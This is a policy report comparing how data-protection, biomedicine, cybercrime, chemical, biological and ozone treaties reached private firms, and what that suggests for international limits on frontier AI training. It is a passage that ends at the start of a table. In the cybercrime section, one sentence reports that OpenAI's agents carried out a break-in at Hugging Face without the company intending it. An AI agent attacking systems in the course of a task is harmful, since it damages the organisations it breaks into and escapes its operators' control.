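Seven member states, including France, Sweden and West Germany, already had general data-protection laws when Convention 108 opened for signature, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981). Those laws followed much the same principles as two resolutions that the organisation's governments had adopted in 1973 and 1974. The treaty made the principles binding on states. Under it, anyone who keeps personal data on a computer must obtain it fairly, use it only in ways compatible with the original purpose, keep it accurate and not hold it longer than necessary. People can find out what a file contains about them and have mistakes corrected.

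Convention 108 applies equally to companies and public bodies. Each Party had to put its principles into domestic law by the time the treaty took effect there, and the drafters did not consider voluntary codes sufficient. The AI convention, by contrast, lets each government choose how to deal with private companies and count voluntary measures toward its obligations.

Convention 108 also gave states a practical reason to join. Parties adopt common principles, and in return other Parties generally may not restrict data flows to them on privacy grounds. Governments had feared that companies would move their records to "data havens" with weak laws, and some had begun to require licences for exporting data. The drafters considered letting each country keep its own standards, as long as it stopped anyone on its territory from processing data about another country's residents in ways the other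 country's law prohibited. They preferred common principles, partly to give people much the same rights everywhere.

The United Kingdom had no general data protection law when the Council of Europe opened its data protection convention for signature in 1981. British companies worried that other countries would stop sending them data, and Parliament passed the Data Protection Act in 1984 so that the country could ratify the convention. This is probably the clearest example of a Council of Europe technology treaty creating new duties for companies.

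The EU's law took longer. The European Commission had waited for the treaty before deciding whether to act, and in July 1981 it recommended that member states ratify by the end of 1982. By 1990 only seven of the twelve had done so, and the Commission proposed a directive. The legislators who adopted it in 1995 wrote in the preamble that its principles gave substance to and amplified those of Convention 108. They also required independent regulators and restricted transfers to countries without adequate protection. The Council of Europe followed the EU by adding similar rules to its own treaty in a 2001 protocol.

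The principles still had little force against large companies. In October 2018, the British regulator fined Facebook £500,000 for letting an app developer harvest its users' data, the maximum under the law in force at the time of the breach. The GDPR, which applied from May 2018, kept most of the old principles but raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In May 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

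Fines on that scale therefore came more than forty years after the treaty opened for signature, and they still depend on the regulator. *Extraterritorial application of the GDPR* reports criticism that the Irish authority lacks rigour in its dealings across the Atlantic. This matters because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

The modernised version of Convention 108 opened for signature in October 2018 but has not entered into force. It would let a committee evaluate whether each Party complies. It needs 38 ratifications, and Moldova's in May 2026 was the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* lists seven EU countries, including Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden,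 that had signed but not ratified. Any four of them could have brought it into force by ratifying. They may not have ratified because they already apply the GDPR, so doing so would change little at home.

Outside Europe, the treaty and EU law have worked together. By 2021, 145 countries had data-protection laws, and the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf found that both the GDPR and Convention 108 had strongly influenced them, according to *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order* (2024). The EU allows personal data to flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, and in judging adequacy it takes membership of Convention 108 into account. *The Modernized Convention on Personal Data Protection*, a paper urging Canada to join, suggests that properly following the new version may be enough to meet the EU's standard.

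The legal scholar Bygrave (2021), in *The ‘Strasbourg Effect’ on data protection in light of the ‘Brussels Effect’*, expects the modernised treaty's influence abroad to depend mainly on the appeal of its ideas, and secondarily on whether the EU uses its market power to encourage states to join. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, is critical of that power and describes the EU as often compelling other countries to adopt its rules without giving them a meaningful say.

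### Biomedicine: a firm ban with fewer members

Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention is much more specific than anything in the AI convention. It allows doctors and scientists to modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. A doctor may edit the blood cells of a patient with sickle-cell disease, because the patient's children will not inherit the change, but a clinic may not edit an embryo to remove the disease from a family line, even if the parents ask for it and the procedure is safe.

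Germany and the United Kingdom did not sign the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine, which Germany thought too permissive and the United Kingdom too restrictive. Many Germans objected to a clause that allows research, in exceptional cases, on people who cannot consent and will not benefit directly, such as some people with dementia. Britain objected mainly to a ban on creating embryos for research, a practice British law had allowed under licence since 1990.

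A state could make a reservation to keep an existing law that conflicted with the treaty, and six did. A reservation would have protected Britain's 1990 law, but probably not later changes such as the 2015 decision to allow mitochondrial donation, in which doctors use a donor's egg to prevent a mother from passing on certain diseases.

Germany and the United Kingdom both ban editing babies' genes, although neither joined the treaty. Germany made it a crime in 1990, seven years before the treaty opened for signature, and the United Kingdom prohibits clinics from implanting edited embryos. A 2001 EU directive on clinical trials also prohibited gene-therapy trials that alter a participant's germ line, the cells that pass genes to children. It applied to drug companies in both countries, since the United Kingdom was then an EU member. The treaty's ban seems to have reflected a view that most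 European legislators already held.

Oviedo's own enforcement is weak. Individuals cannot bring a case under it alone, though they can cite it in a human-rights case. The treaty allows the European Court of Human Rights to give advisory opinions on its interpretation. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee made the first request, about involuntary psychiatric treatment, but the court decided in 2021 that the request was outside its competence.

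The treaty also did not bind the first scientist known to have broken its central rule. In China, which had not joined, He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. After the births, a Chinese court jailed him for three years for practising medicine illegally.

The AI negotiators instead dropped the bans in their 2022 draft, and the United States, Japan and Britain have signed the resulting convention. Oviedo's record suggests that keeping the bans would have lost them some members, but Oviedo's 29 ratifications are still far more than the AI convention has.

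### Cybercrime: reaching companies through the police

Each Party to the Budapest Convention must make certain acts criminal, including breaking into computers and damaging data, and must give its police specific powers to obtain electronic evidence. Suppose someone breaks into a hospital's network in Lisbon from an email account:

1. The Portuguese police order the email provider to preserve its records before it deletes them, for up to 90 days.
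2. They then obtain an order requiring the provider to hand over the account holder's details.
3. If the records are in another Party, they ask that country's contact point, which must be available at all hours, to have them preserved there, and follow up with a formal request.

The provider's duty comes from Portuguese law, and a Portuguese court can punish a refusal. But the treaty specifies the power that Portugal must create, so the government has less choice than it would under the AI convention.

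Prosecutors can also use national procedure against a company with no local office. In 2007 a Belgian prosecutor asked Yahoo, in California, for information about the users of email accounts involved in fraud. Yahoo replied that the prosecutor should go through the American authorities. In 2015 Belgium's highest court upheld a €44,000 fine against Yahoo for not providing the information, because the company actively offered its service to people in Belgium. The prosecutor made the request under Belgian law five years before Belgium ratified the Budapest Convention, so the power to make it did not come from the treaty.

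The treaty also requires Parties to make companies liable for computer crimes that a manager commits for the company's benefit, or that poor supervision makes possible. This rule would probably not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, because the crimes require intent and OpenAI did not mean its agents to attack anyone. The treaty does not require companies to make secure products. The EU imposed that requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, a product-safety law for software and connected devices. Most of the act's duties start in December 2027.

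### Why the United States joined

The United States helped to negotiate the Budapest Convention and ratified it in 2006. Its own law already met nearly all the requirements, so joining required few changes, and it gained faster help from foreign police. The American government also wanted other countries to close gaps in their laws. In 2000, the ILOVEYOU virus infected millions of computers, but prosecutors in the Philippines dropped their case against the student they suspected because the country had no suitable law against computer crime. Negotiators had also moved the provisions on racist material online into a separate protocol, which the United States has not joined because of its free speech protections.

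The American reservation under the treaty's federal clause had little practical effect because federal law covers almost any computer connected to the internet. It mainly concerns local cases, such as tampering with a computer that has no outside connection, which American states deal with themselves. Other countries' reservations are similarly narrow. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime*, New Zealand, which joined in 2025, kept the right not to let police use surveillance warrants to intercept traffic data for offences carrying less than seven years in prison. Because the treaty lists the provisions that allow reservations, states could adjust the details without removing the main offences.

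Membership has kept growing. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) counted 82 Parties in June. Seychelles and Kazakhstan have joined since, although the treaty will not bind them until early 2027. Russia never signed. It objected to a clause that lets police obtain data stored in another country with the consent of someone entitled to disclose it. It campaigned at the United Nations for a replacement treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024.

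By December 2025, about 134 states had criminal offences largely matching the convention's, up from 70 in 2013, according to the Council of Europe. Only 104 had matching police powers, the part of the treaty that affects companies. At least 53 of the 134 states had not joined the treaty, so many governments seem to have used it as a model without accepting its obligations. Some would have outlawed hacking anyway as it became a problem for them, so the treaty's own effect is hard to measure.

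States have been slower to agree on direct requests to companies abroad. A second protocol, opened in 2022, would let investigators in one Party request subscriber information directly from a provider in another. By December 2025, 52 states had signed it and two had ratified it, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. Hungary ratified it in February 2026, but the protocol needs five ratifications to take effect. Meanwhile, the EU adopted a regulation in 2023 that lets authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce evidence, with fines for noncompliance of up to 2% of worldwide turnover.

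### Did the treaties cause the changes?

All three treaties partly recorded laws that some countries already had: Sweden's data protection law, Germany's ban on editing embryos, and computer crime law in the United States. They had more effect in countries that lacked such a law and expected to gain something by joining. Convention 108 offered freer movement of data, and Budapest offered help with investigations. Oviedo offered few such benefits and has the fewest members, though its subject is also more divisive.

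The AI convention gives governments little practical reason to join. Ratifying it does not make it easier for a country's companies to sell AI in Europe, and the AI Act has no equivalent of the EU's system for approving data transfers to countries with adequate protection. The EU could create one, for example by accepting risk assessments from countries that had joined the convention and required thorough testing. It would have to check the testing requirement separately, because a country can comply with the convention without requiring any testing.

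The order of events was also different for AI. The European Commission waited for the data protection treaty and then built on it, but it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before the first draft of the AI convention. The Council of Europe lists the Act among the texts its negotiators took into account. The Act's duties for frontier developers began in August 2025, but the convention still needs three more ratifications. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records the latest, by Bosnia and Herzegovina, on 28 October 2026. The convention therefore cannot be the basis for EU law on frontier models the way Convention 108 was for EU law on personal data.

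The Council of Europe's AI convention could influence countries that have no AI law, as Convention 108 did with data protection. But it would give them only general principles. A legislature that wanted to require tests for dangerous capabilities would find more to copy in the EU's Code of Practice.

The AI convention might also preserve some protection if a country's market law changed. When the United Kingdom left the EU, it became free to amend its version of the GDPR, and did so in 2025, but Convention 108 still binds it. The AI convention's minimum protection would be much lower than Convention 108's.

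The United States ratified the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime because doing so required little change to its own law, and it could ratify the AI convention for the same reason. Its frontier developers would then have no new duties.

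## Which arms-control and environmental treaties changed what private firms did?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 got chemical companies to stop making nearly all ozone-depleting substances. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 opened thousands of civilian chemical plants to international inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union hid a huge weapons programme from the other Parties for well over a decade. Like the Council of Europe's treaties, all three bound companies only through domestic law. But the ozone and chemical treaties left governments far less choice about what that law should contain, and countries that stayed out of them lost trade.

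### How often do treaties work?

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the broadest statistical study of this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They searched about 24,000 records for studies measuring the effects of treaties among more than two countries, and found 224. Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 gave enough detail to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 treaties. Some popular accounts overstate the study's size. *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article, describes an analysis of 250,000 agreements, which is roughly how many treaties exist.

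Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. On average, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. In the studies, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a trade treaty, with less. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments sign human-rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they ignore them.

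The team also compared four features of treaty design. Outside trade and finance, the only feature associated with better results was enforcement, where a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no measurable difference. The Council of Europe's AI convention relies on oversight and transparency, without penalties. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties of this kind are unlikely to be worth the effort.

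There are several reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. To compare outcomes as different as emissions and child labour, the researchers converted each result to a z-statistic:

z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

A z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. If one treaty cut pollution by an estimated 2% with a standard error of 0.5 points, z is 4. If another cut it by an estimated 40% with a standard error of 20 points, z is only 2, although the second treaty may have achieved far more. The z-statistic mostly shows how confident a researcher can be that an effect exists, so a large effect can have a low z if the data are limited or noisy.

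Countries also choose which treaties to join. In 2005 the political scientist Jana von Stein argued that an apparent success of the International Monetary Fund's rules came largely from this choice, because the countries that accepted the rules were already likely to follow them. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to von Stein, argues that treaties can attract willing governments and still change what those governments do. Human rights treaties can look less effective than they are if governments with bad records join to improve their reputations. Countries' choice of treaties could also explain some of the result on enforcement, since governments may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply.

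An average across 53 treaties is also a poor guide to any one of them, and an arms race that a treaty prevented is hard to measure. Most of the outcomes describe countries rather than companies, so case studies of individual treaties are more useful for seeing how a treaty affects a company's decisions.

### Chemical weapons: inspectors in civilian plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 Parties. They may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and each must make it a crime for people and companies under its jurisdiction to do so. The treaty also covers ordinary industry, because many of the relevant chemicals have peaceful uses. Phosgene, for example, caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War and is used to make mattress foam.

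Suppose a British company makes 5,000 tonnes of phosgene a year. The treaty reaches it in four steps:

1. The treaty lists phosgene in Schedule 3, its category for chemicals with large civilian uses, and requires the UK to declare any site that makes more than 30 tonnes a year.
2. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996, the British implementing law, lets the government demand the figures from the company and prosecute it if it refuses.
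3. The government passes the declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. It must do so within 90 days of the end of the year, and must send a forecast at least 60 days before the next one begins, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.
4. The OPCW can inspect any site that makes more than 200 tonnes. The company gets five days' notice, and the inspectors have up to 24 hours to check that the plant matches the declaration and is not making a weapon.

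The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers chemicals that aren't on its lists. A site must normally be declared if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many nerve and blister agents. Foreign officials may inspect a chemical company's site, whereas a toymaker in the EU usually certifies its own product.

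OPCW inspections are infrequent. The organisation used to plan 241 industrial inspections a year, but cut the number to 200 for 2024 and 2025. With roughly 5,000 sites open to inspection, that averages one visit per site every 25 years, although plants handling riskier chemicals get more. The system also depends on governments submitting their declarations. In April 2026 the OPCW was still tracking declarations for 2024 in its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

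The best-known violations are by governments. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces kept using chemical weapons, including chlorine, which is not on the treaty's lists because it is widely used to treat water. The other Parties suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, in 2021. Britain accused Russia of using a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, and the Parties added such agents to the lists the following year. The treaty also lets any Party demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country. No government asked for one in the treaty's first 25 years, even over Syria, probably because governments wanted to avoid both the embarrassment of a false accusation and the need to respond to a true one.

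The treaty's main effect on industry is to make it risky to hide weapons production in a civilian plant. It is hard to say how many companies it stopped, though some had been willing to help. In the 1980s the West German company Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant, and a German court jailed its head in 1990 under laws that predated the treaty. Export controls and criminal law might have deterred most later suppliers without a treaty.

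American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their trade association had helped work out inspection procedures that would protect trade secrets, such as letting a plant cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. The association also warned that staying out of the treaty could cost its members as much as $600 million a year in sales, because the treaty bars Parties from trading certain listed chemicals with non-Parties. The U.S. Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, days before it took effect.

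### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. It requires each member state to prohibit them on its own territory, so a company that made one would break the law in Britain or the United States. But it does not require companies to declare anything, and it has no inspectorate. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, the treaty relies on voluntary confidence-building measures, consultation between governments and complaints to the UN Security Council.

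The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its text and records, but it expanded its biological weapons programme anyway. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and officially made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to go and check. The West learned the scale of the programme only after senior scientists began defecting in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

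*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements and concludes that self-reporting is not enough. But inspections might not have exposed Biopreparat, because the fermenters that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a plant may be able to clean out its tanks before inspectors arrive.

In 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the treaty. On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the draft "even with changes". According to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, Mahley said that inspections could expose American companies' proprietary information and American biodefence work, and had "almost no chance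 of discovering anything useful" in guilty countries, which could keep their real work at undeclared sites.

The American drug industry had long opposed routine treaty inspections. It had more reason to worry than the chemical industry, since a company may have spent years developing the microbe that produces a drug, and a visitor could carry off a few cells on a swab. Drug companies already let government safety inspectors into their plants, but those inspectors usually work for a regulator that the company knows and can take to court. Treaty inspectors might come from a country with a competing industry.

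In a 2010 account quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), Mahley named another obstacle, calling the Chemical Weapons Convention an "albatross" around the negotiations because many Western delegations had taken it as their model. A chemical inspector can compare the tonnes entering a plant with the tonnes leaving it, but this works much less well for bacteria because a single vial can grow into a dangerous quantity in days.

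The British specialists Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, said that administration would have embraced the protocol. The United States was the only country at the talks that did not support it, though some observers think the negotiations would have stalled anyway because a few governments were holding out for concessions that would have weakened the treaty. That December the United States also proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, again without support from any other country, according to the Arms Control Association, and the treaty still has no inspectors.

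Companies are therefore subject to a criminal ban that few of them ever had a reason to break, and they have no duty to show that they are obeying it.

### The ozone layer: quotas, trade and money

Industry used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and electronics cleaning because they worked well, did not burn and were hardly toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it took effect in 1989.

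The protocol limits how much of each group of substances a country may produce and consume. Because nobody could count every leaking refrigerator, the negotiators defined consumption in terms that a customs office could check:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol defined a country's consumption of CFCs as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that made 100,000 tonnes, imported 10,000 and exported 30,000 consumed 80,000. The original protocol required rich countries to halve their consumption by 1998, which would have cut this country's to 40,000 tonnes. Governments then had to pass the limit on to companies. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, gave each American producer an allowance based on its 1986 output. A company that exceeded its allowance broke American law, and an inspector could prove it from the sales records.

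Four other parts of the design made the limits stick:

- **Trade.** Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-Parties, and later products such as refrigerators that contained them. From 1993 they could not subtract exports to non-Parties from their own consumption. If 10,000 tonnes of the exports in the example went to non-Parties, the country's consumption rose to 90,000.
- **Time.** Developing countries that used little got ten extra years to comply.
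- **Money.** In 1990 the Parties set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of conversion. A refrigerator factory in India could get a grant for new equipment. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.
- **Adjustment.** The Parties can tighten the limits on substances already covered by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus, and the new limits bind everyone, including those who voted against. Adding a new substance takes an amendment, which each country has to ratify.

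The adjustment procedure mattered because the 1987 targets were too weak to save the ozone layer. The Parties agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996. By contrast, an amendment to the AI convention takes effect only when every Party has accepted it.

Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within about a decade (Dugoua, 2021, *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*). The world has now phased out about 98% of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol controls.

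### Did the producers already have substitutes?

The companies' role in this success is disputed. The industry fought regulation for years, and European producers such as France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. DuPont, an American company and the world's largest producer, broke with the industry in 1986 and supported an international cap on growth. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) reports that many observers saw this as a gamble on DuPont's lead in developing substitutes. The company had spent some $70 million on them in the late 1970s. If the substitutes were nearly ready, the treaty may only have formalized a change that was about to happen anyway.

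Dugoua tested this by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned fourteen candidate substitutes, and comparing them with counts for similar industrial molecules that had no connection to ozone. Few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the trend was flat. After the 1987 treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, and articles by 500%. A second method, which compared the substitutes with a weighted mix of other molecules, gave smaller increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles.

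The number of patents climbed gradually after the treaty was signed, rather than in the sudden burst that would be expected if companies had already finished their inventions. Chemists had known the molecules for decades, but companies had to find out whether they were toxic, how to make them cheaply and how to adapt machines to them. DuPont raised its research spending to more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989, and thirteen producers pooled their toxicity tests. The patents are not conclusive evidence, since DuPont had restarted its research in 1986, probably because it expected regulation. But they make it unlikely that the treaty was unnecessary.

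Falkner adds that companies also influenced the treaty. Governments had no laboratories of their own looking for substitutes, so they relied on the companies to judge which deadlines were feasible. The 1987 treaty did not cover HCFCs, the early replacements that producers favoured, although they still damaged the ozone layer a little. The next replacements, HFCs, do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and the Parties did not agree to cut them until 2016.

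Dugoua attributes the treaty's growth to a modest but binding limit, which pushed companies to innovate and so made the next limit cheaper and easier to agree on. This is the best argument for starting with a weak treaty, but it depends on the first version being binding. A treaty that lets a government choose voluntary measures gives companies little reason to innovate.

Some companies broke the ban on CFCs. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which should have been falling steadily, had been rising since about 2012. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam manufacturers were using the banned gas because it was cheaper. China cracked down, and emissions had dropped back by 2019. The EIA, a campaign group that had investigated the Chinese factories, says in its *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation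 of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) that the episode exposed weaknesses in the protocol's institutions. The protocol has no inspectors, and it was atmospheric measurements that revealed the violations. The World Bank notes that the protocol mostly helps countries return to compliance and keeps penalties for extreme cases.

### Five differences between the treaties

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Ozone layer |
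|---|---|---|---|
| What the treaty controls | Weapons, plus declared production of certain chemicals | Weapons only | Tonnes of listed substances |
| How visible it is | Large plants and their records; small secret batches are hard to find | A weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant | Sales and customs records; anyone can sample the air |
| Who produces it | Thousands of civilian plants | Any country with a drug industry could | A small group of chemical companies |
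| Substitutes | Industry could keep its peaceful uses | Industry could keep its peaceful uses | Known molecules that needed years of work |
| What non-Parties lost | Trade in some listed chemicals | Nothing | Trade in CFCs and products containing them |

Having few producers made the ozone treaty easier, but it can't be essential, because the chemical treaty works with thousands. Visibility and trade seem to matter more. The two treaties that changed industry's routines controlled things that inspectors or customs officers could count, and staying outside them was expensive. Three cases are too few to prove this, but the pattern fits Hoffman and colleagues' findings that trade treaties work and that penalties help other kinds of treaty.

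### How far does this apply to frontier training?

DeSombre calls the ozone case "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular" in *The experience of the Montreal Protocol*. Training frontier AI models resembles the ozone case in some ways and the biological case in others.

Governments can count training compute, as the AI Act does, much as they counted tonnes of CFCs. But a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whatever year it is released, while the same amount of compute yields a better model as methods improve. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that a cap on compute would therefore not stop AI from advancing. Suppose that each year better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability. After three years, a run at a cap of 10^26 operations would match one that needed 8 × 10^26 when the treaty began. The parties could keep lowering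 the cap, as they did for CFCs, but they would first have to agree on how much the methods had improved, and companies keep their best methods secret.

Large data centres are hard to hide. Each uses as much power as a city, and Finke cites estimates that even the fastest take between four months and a year to build, so rivals would get some warning. It is much harder to see what the chips inside are doing, because the same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Vaccine plants pose a similar problem because they can also make biological weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that most of the tools for checking are not yet mature. There is also no equivalent of the atmosphere, where any scientist could measure traces of a secret training run.

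Developers could also object, as the drug industry did, that inspections would expose trade secrets, since an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the whole product. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that inspectors can do their work without exposing trade secrets when both sides plan for it, but those inspectors had decades of experience with chemical plants to draw on.

Like CFC production, frontier training has few producers, but others catch up quickly. Finke estimates that China's best models are about seven months behind America's, and a company can learn a lot by studying a rival's published weights or distilling its model. A small CFC factory outside the treaty did little harm, and the ozone layer could recover while it ran, but one developer outside an AI agreement might build the model the agreement was meant to prevent.

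The comparison with the ozone treaty probably fails worst on substitutes. Refrigerator buyers wanted cold food and did not care which gas was in the pipes, so DuPont could sell them a different one. Customers of frontier developers, however, want the models' ability itself. A treaty could still reward safer ways of building equally useful models, and a developer that had found one might lobby for limits that hurt its competitors, as DuPont did. But a cap on compute would also push companies to get more ability out of each operation. Innovation made the ozone limits easier to keep, whereas here it could defeat the cap's purpose while every company complied.

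Advanced AI chips are the closest equivalent to CFCs for a treaty that restricts trade with non-Parties, because a handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few other places control the main steps in making them. A country that had to import its chips might join such a treaty to keep its supply. The threat of losing chips would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of them, and China has been building its own supply since Washington began to restrict exports. When the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, the largest CFC producer was American and its government wanted a treaty. The countries that needed persuading were mostly smaller buyers and producers. For frontier AI, they would include the United States and China, the two most important countries in the field.

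## Could a new treaty reach frontier training directly?

A treaty could reach frontier training if it specified which training runs governments must stop or license, and if governments could check one another's compliance. Researchers have drafted treaties that would do this. Others have proposed certifying countries that regulate AI well, or starting with general principles and adding limits later. All of these would bind developers only through implementing laws. The larger obstacle is political, because the United States rejects international control of AI, and a limit on frontier training would have little effect without US participation.

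### Pausing or banning large runs

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional" treaty, under which a developer could train a very large model only while government testers were satisfied with it. The treaty would reach the developer in four steps:

1. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set a threshold of training compute and revise it as methods change.
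2. Each Party passes a law requiring audits of every developer above the threshold, ideally including military ones.
3. A public body tests the model at intervals during training, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private auditors check the company's security and risk management.
4. If an institute finds the risk unacceptable, the Party must make sure that development pauses.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer decides which test result is unacceptable. This treaty would have a public body decide instead, while the model was still in training.

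The proposal depends heavily on tests that are not yet reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, points out that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A government under pressure from its industry could use that uncertainty to let training continue. Other Parties might struggle to object, because an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country and would have to accept other institutes' results for the rest.

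*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations without waiting for test results. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. The 50,000-chip run in the earlier example would pass the approval threshold after eight minutes of computing and the ban threshold after fourteen hours. The draft would also have banned DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, which used about 4 × 10^24 operations.

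The ban would last until researchers had shown they could reliably control such systems, which could take decades. People could keep using existing models. A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement, and each government would enforce it on its own companies. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would also affect universities and small firms.

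Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Such a model could do harm merely by running, they argue, and controlling every use of it would be much more invasive than controlling training. Developers have released much stronger models since their draft agreement appeared in November 2025. If any of those models is already that dangerous, the draft's controls on training would no longer be enough.

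The case for such a long ban depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and accept that their plan would give up useful AI and impose costs on industry. Someone who thought the chance was far smaller would probably prefer the conditional treaty, which lets training continue when the tests show no cause for alarm.

### Thresholds that go out of date

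Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, so the proposed thresholds vary widely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, sets the threshold at 10^21 operations, which the 50,000-chip run would pass in 50 seconds. The campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25, the same figure the AI Act uses.

Better methods would weaken any fixed threshold, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Suppose someone hides sixteen chips, the most the draft allows outside monitored sites, and each performs 10^15 operations per second with 40% of that in use. Reaching 10^24 operations would take:

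10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

After two years of progress at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 200 days. A single invention can also reduce the compute required. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

Miotti and Wasil want the Parties to meet at least once a year to review the threshold, and other researchers want reviews every couple of months. The conditional treaty leaves the reviews to the institutes, so states don't have to renegotiate the text. But the threshold affects more people as it falls, and Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become powerful enough to matter.

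They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. By their estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence agencies to look for secret work. They cite the restrictions on nuclear research as a precedent. This seems the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because a useful idea can fit in an email. A government could also easily abuse the power to decide which computer science is forbidden. Lowering the threshold every year would be more acceptable and might work for a while, but it cannot provide the decades that the draft is meant to provide.

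### What inspectors would have to see

To check compliance, governments would need to know where the advanced chips and large data centres are, and what the chips are computing.

| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
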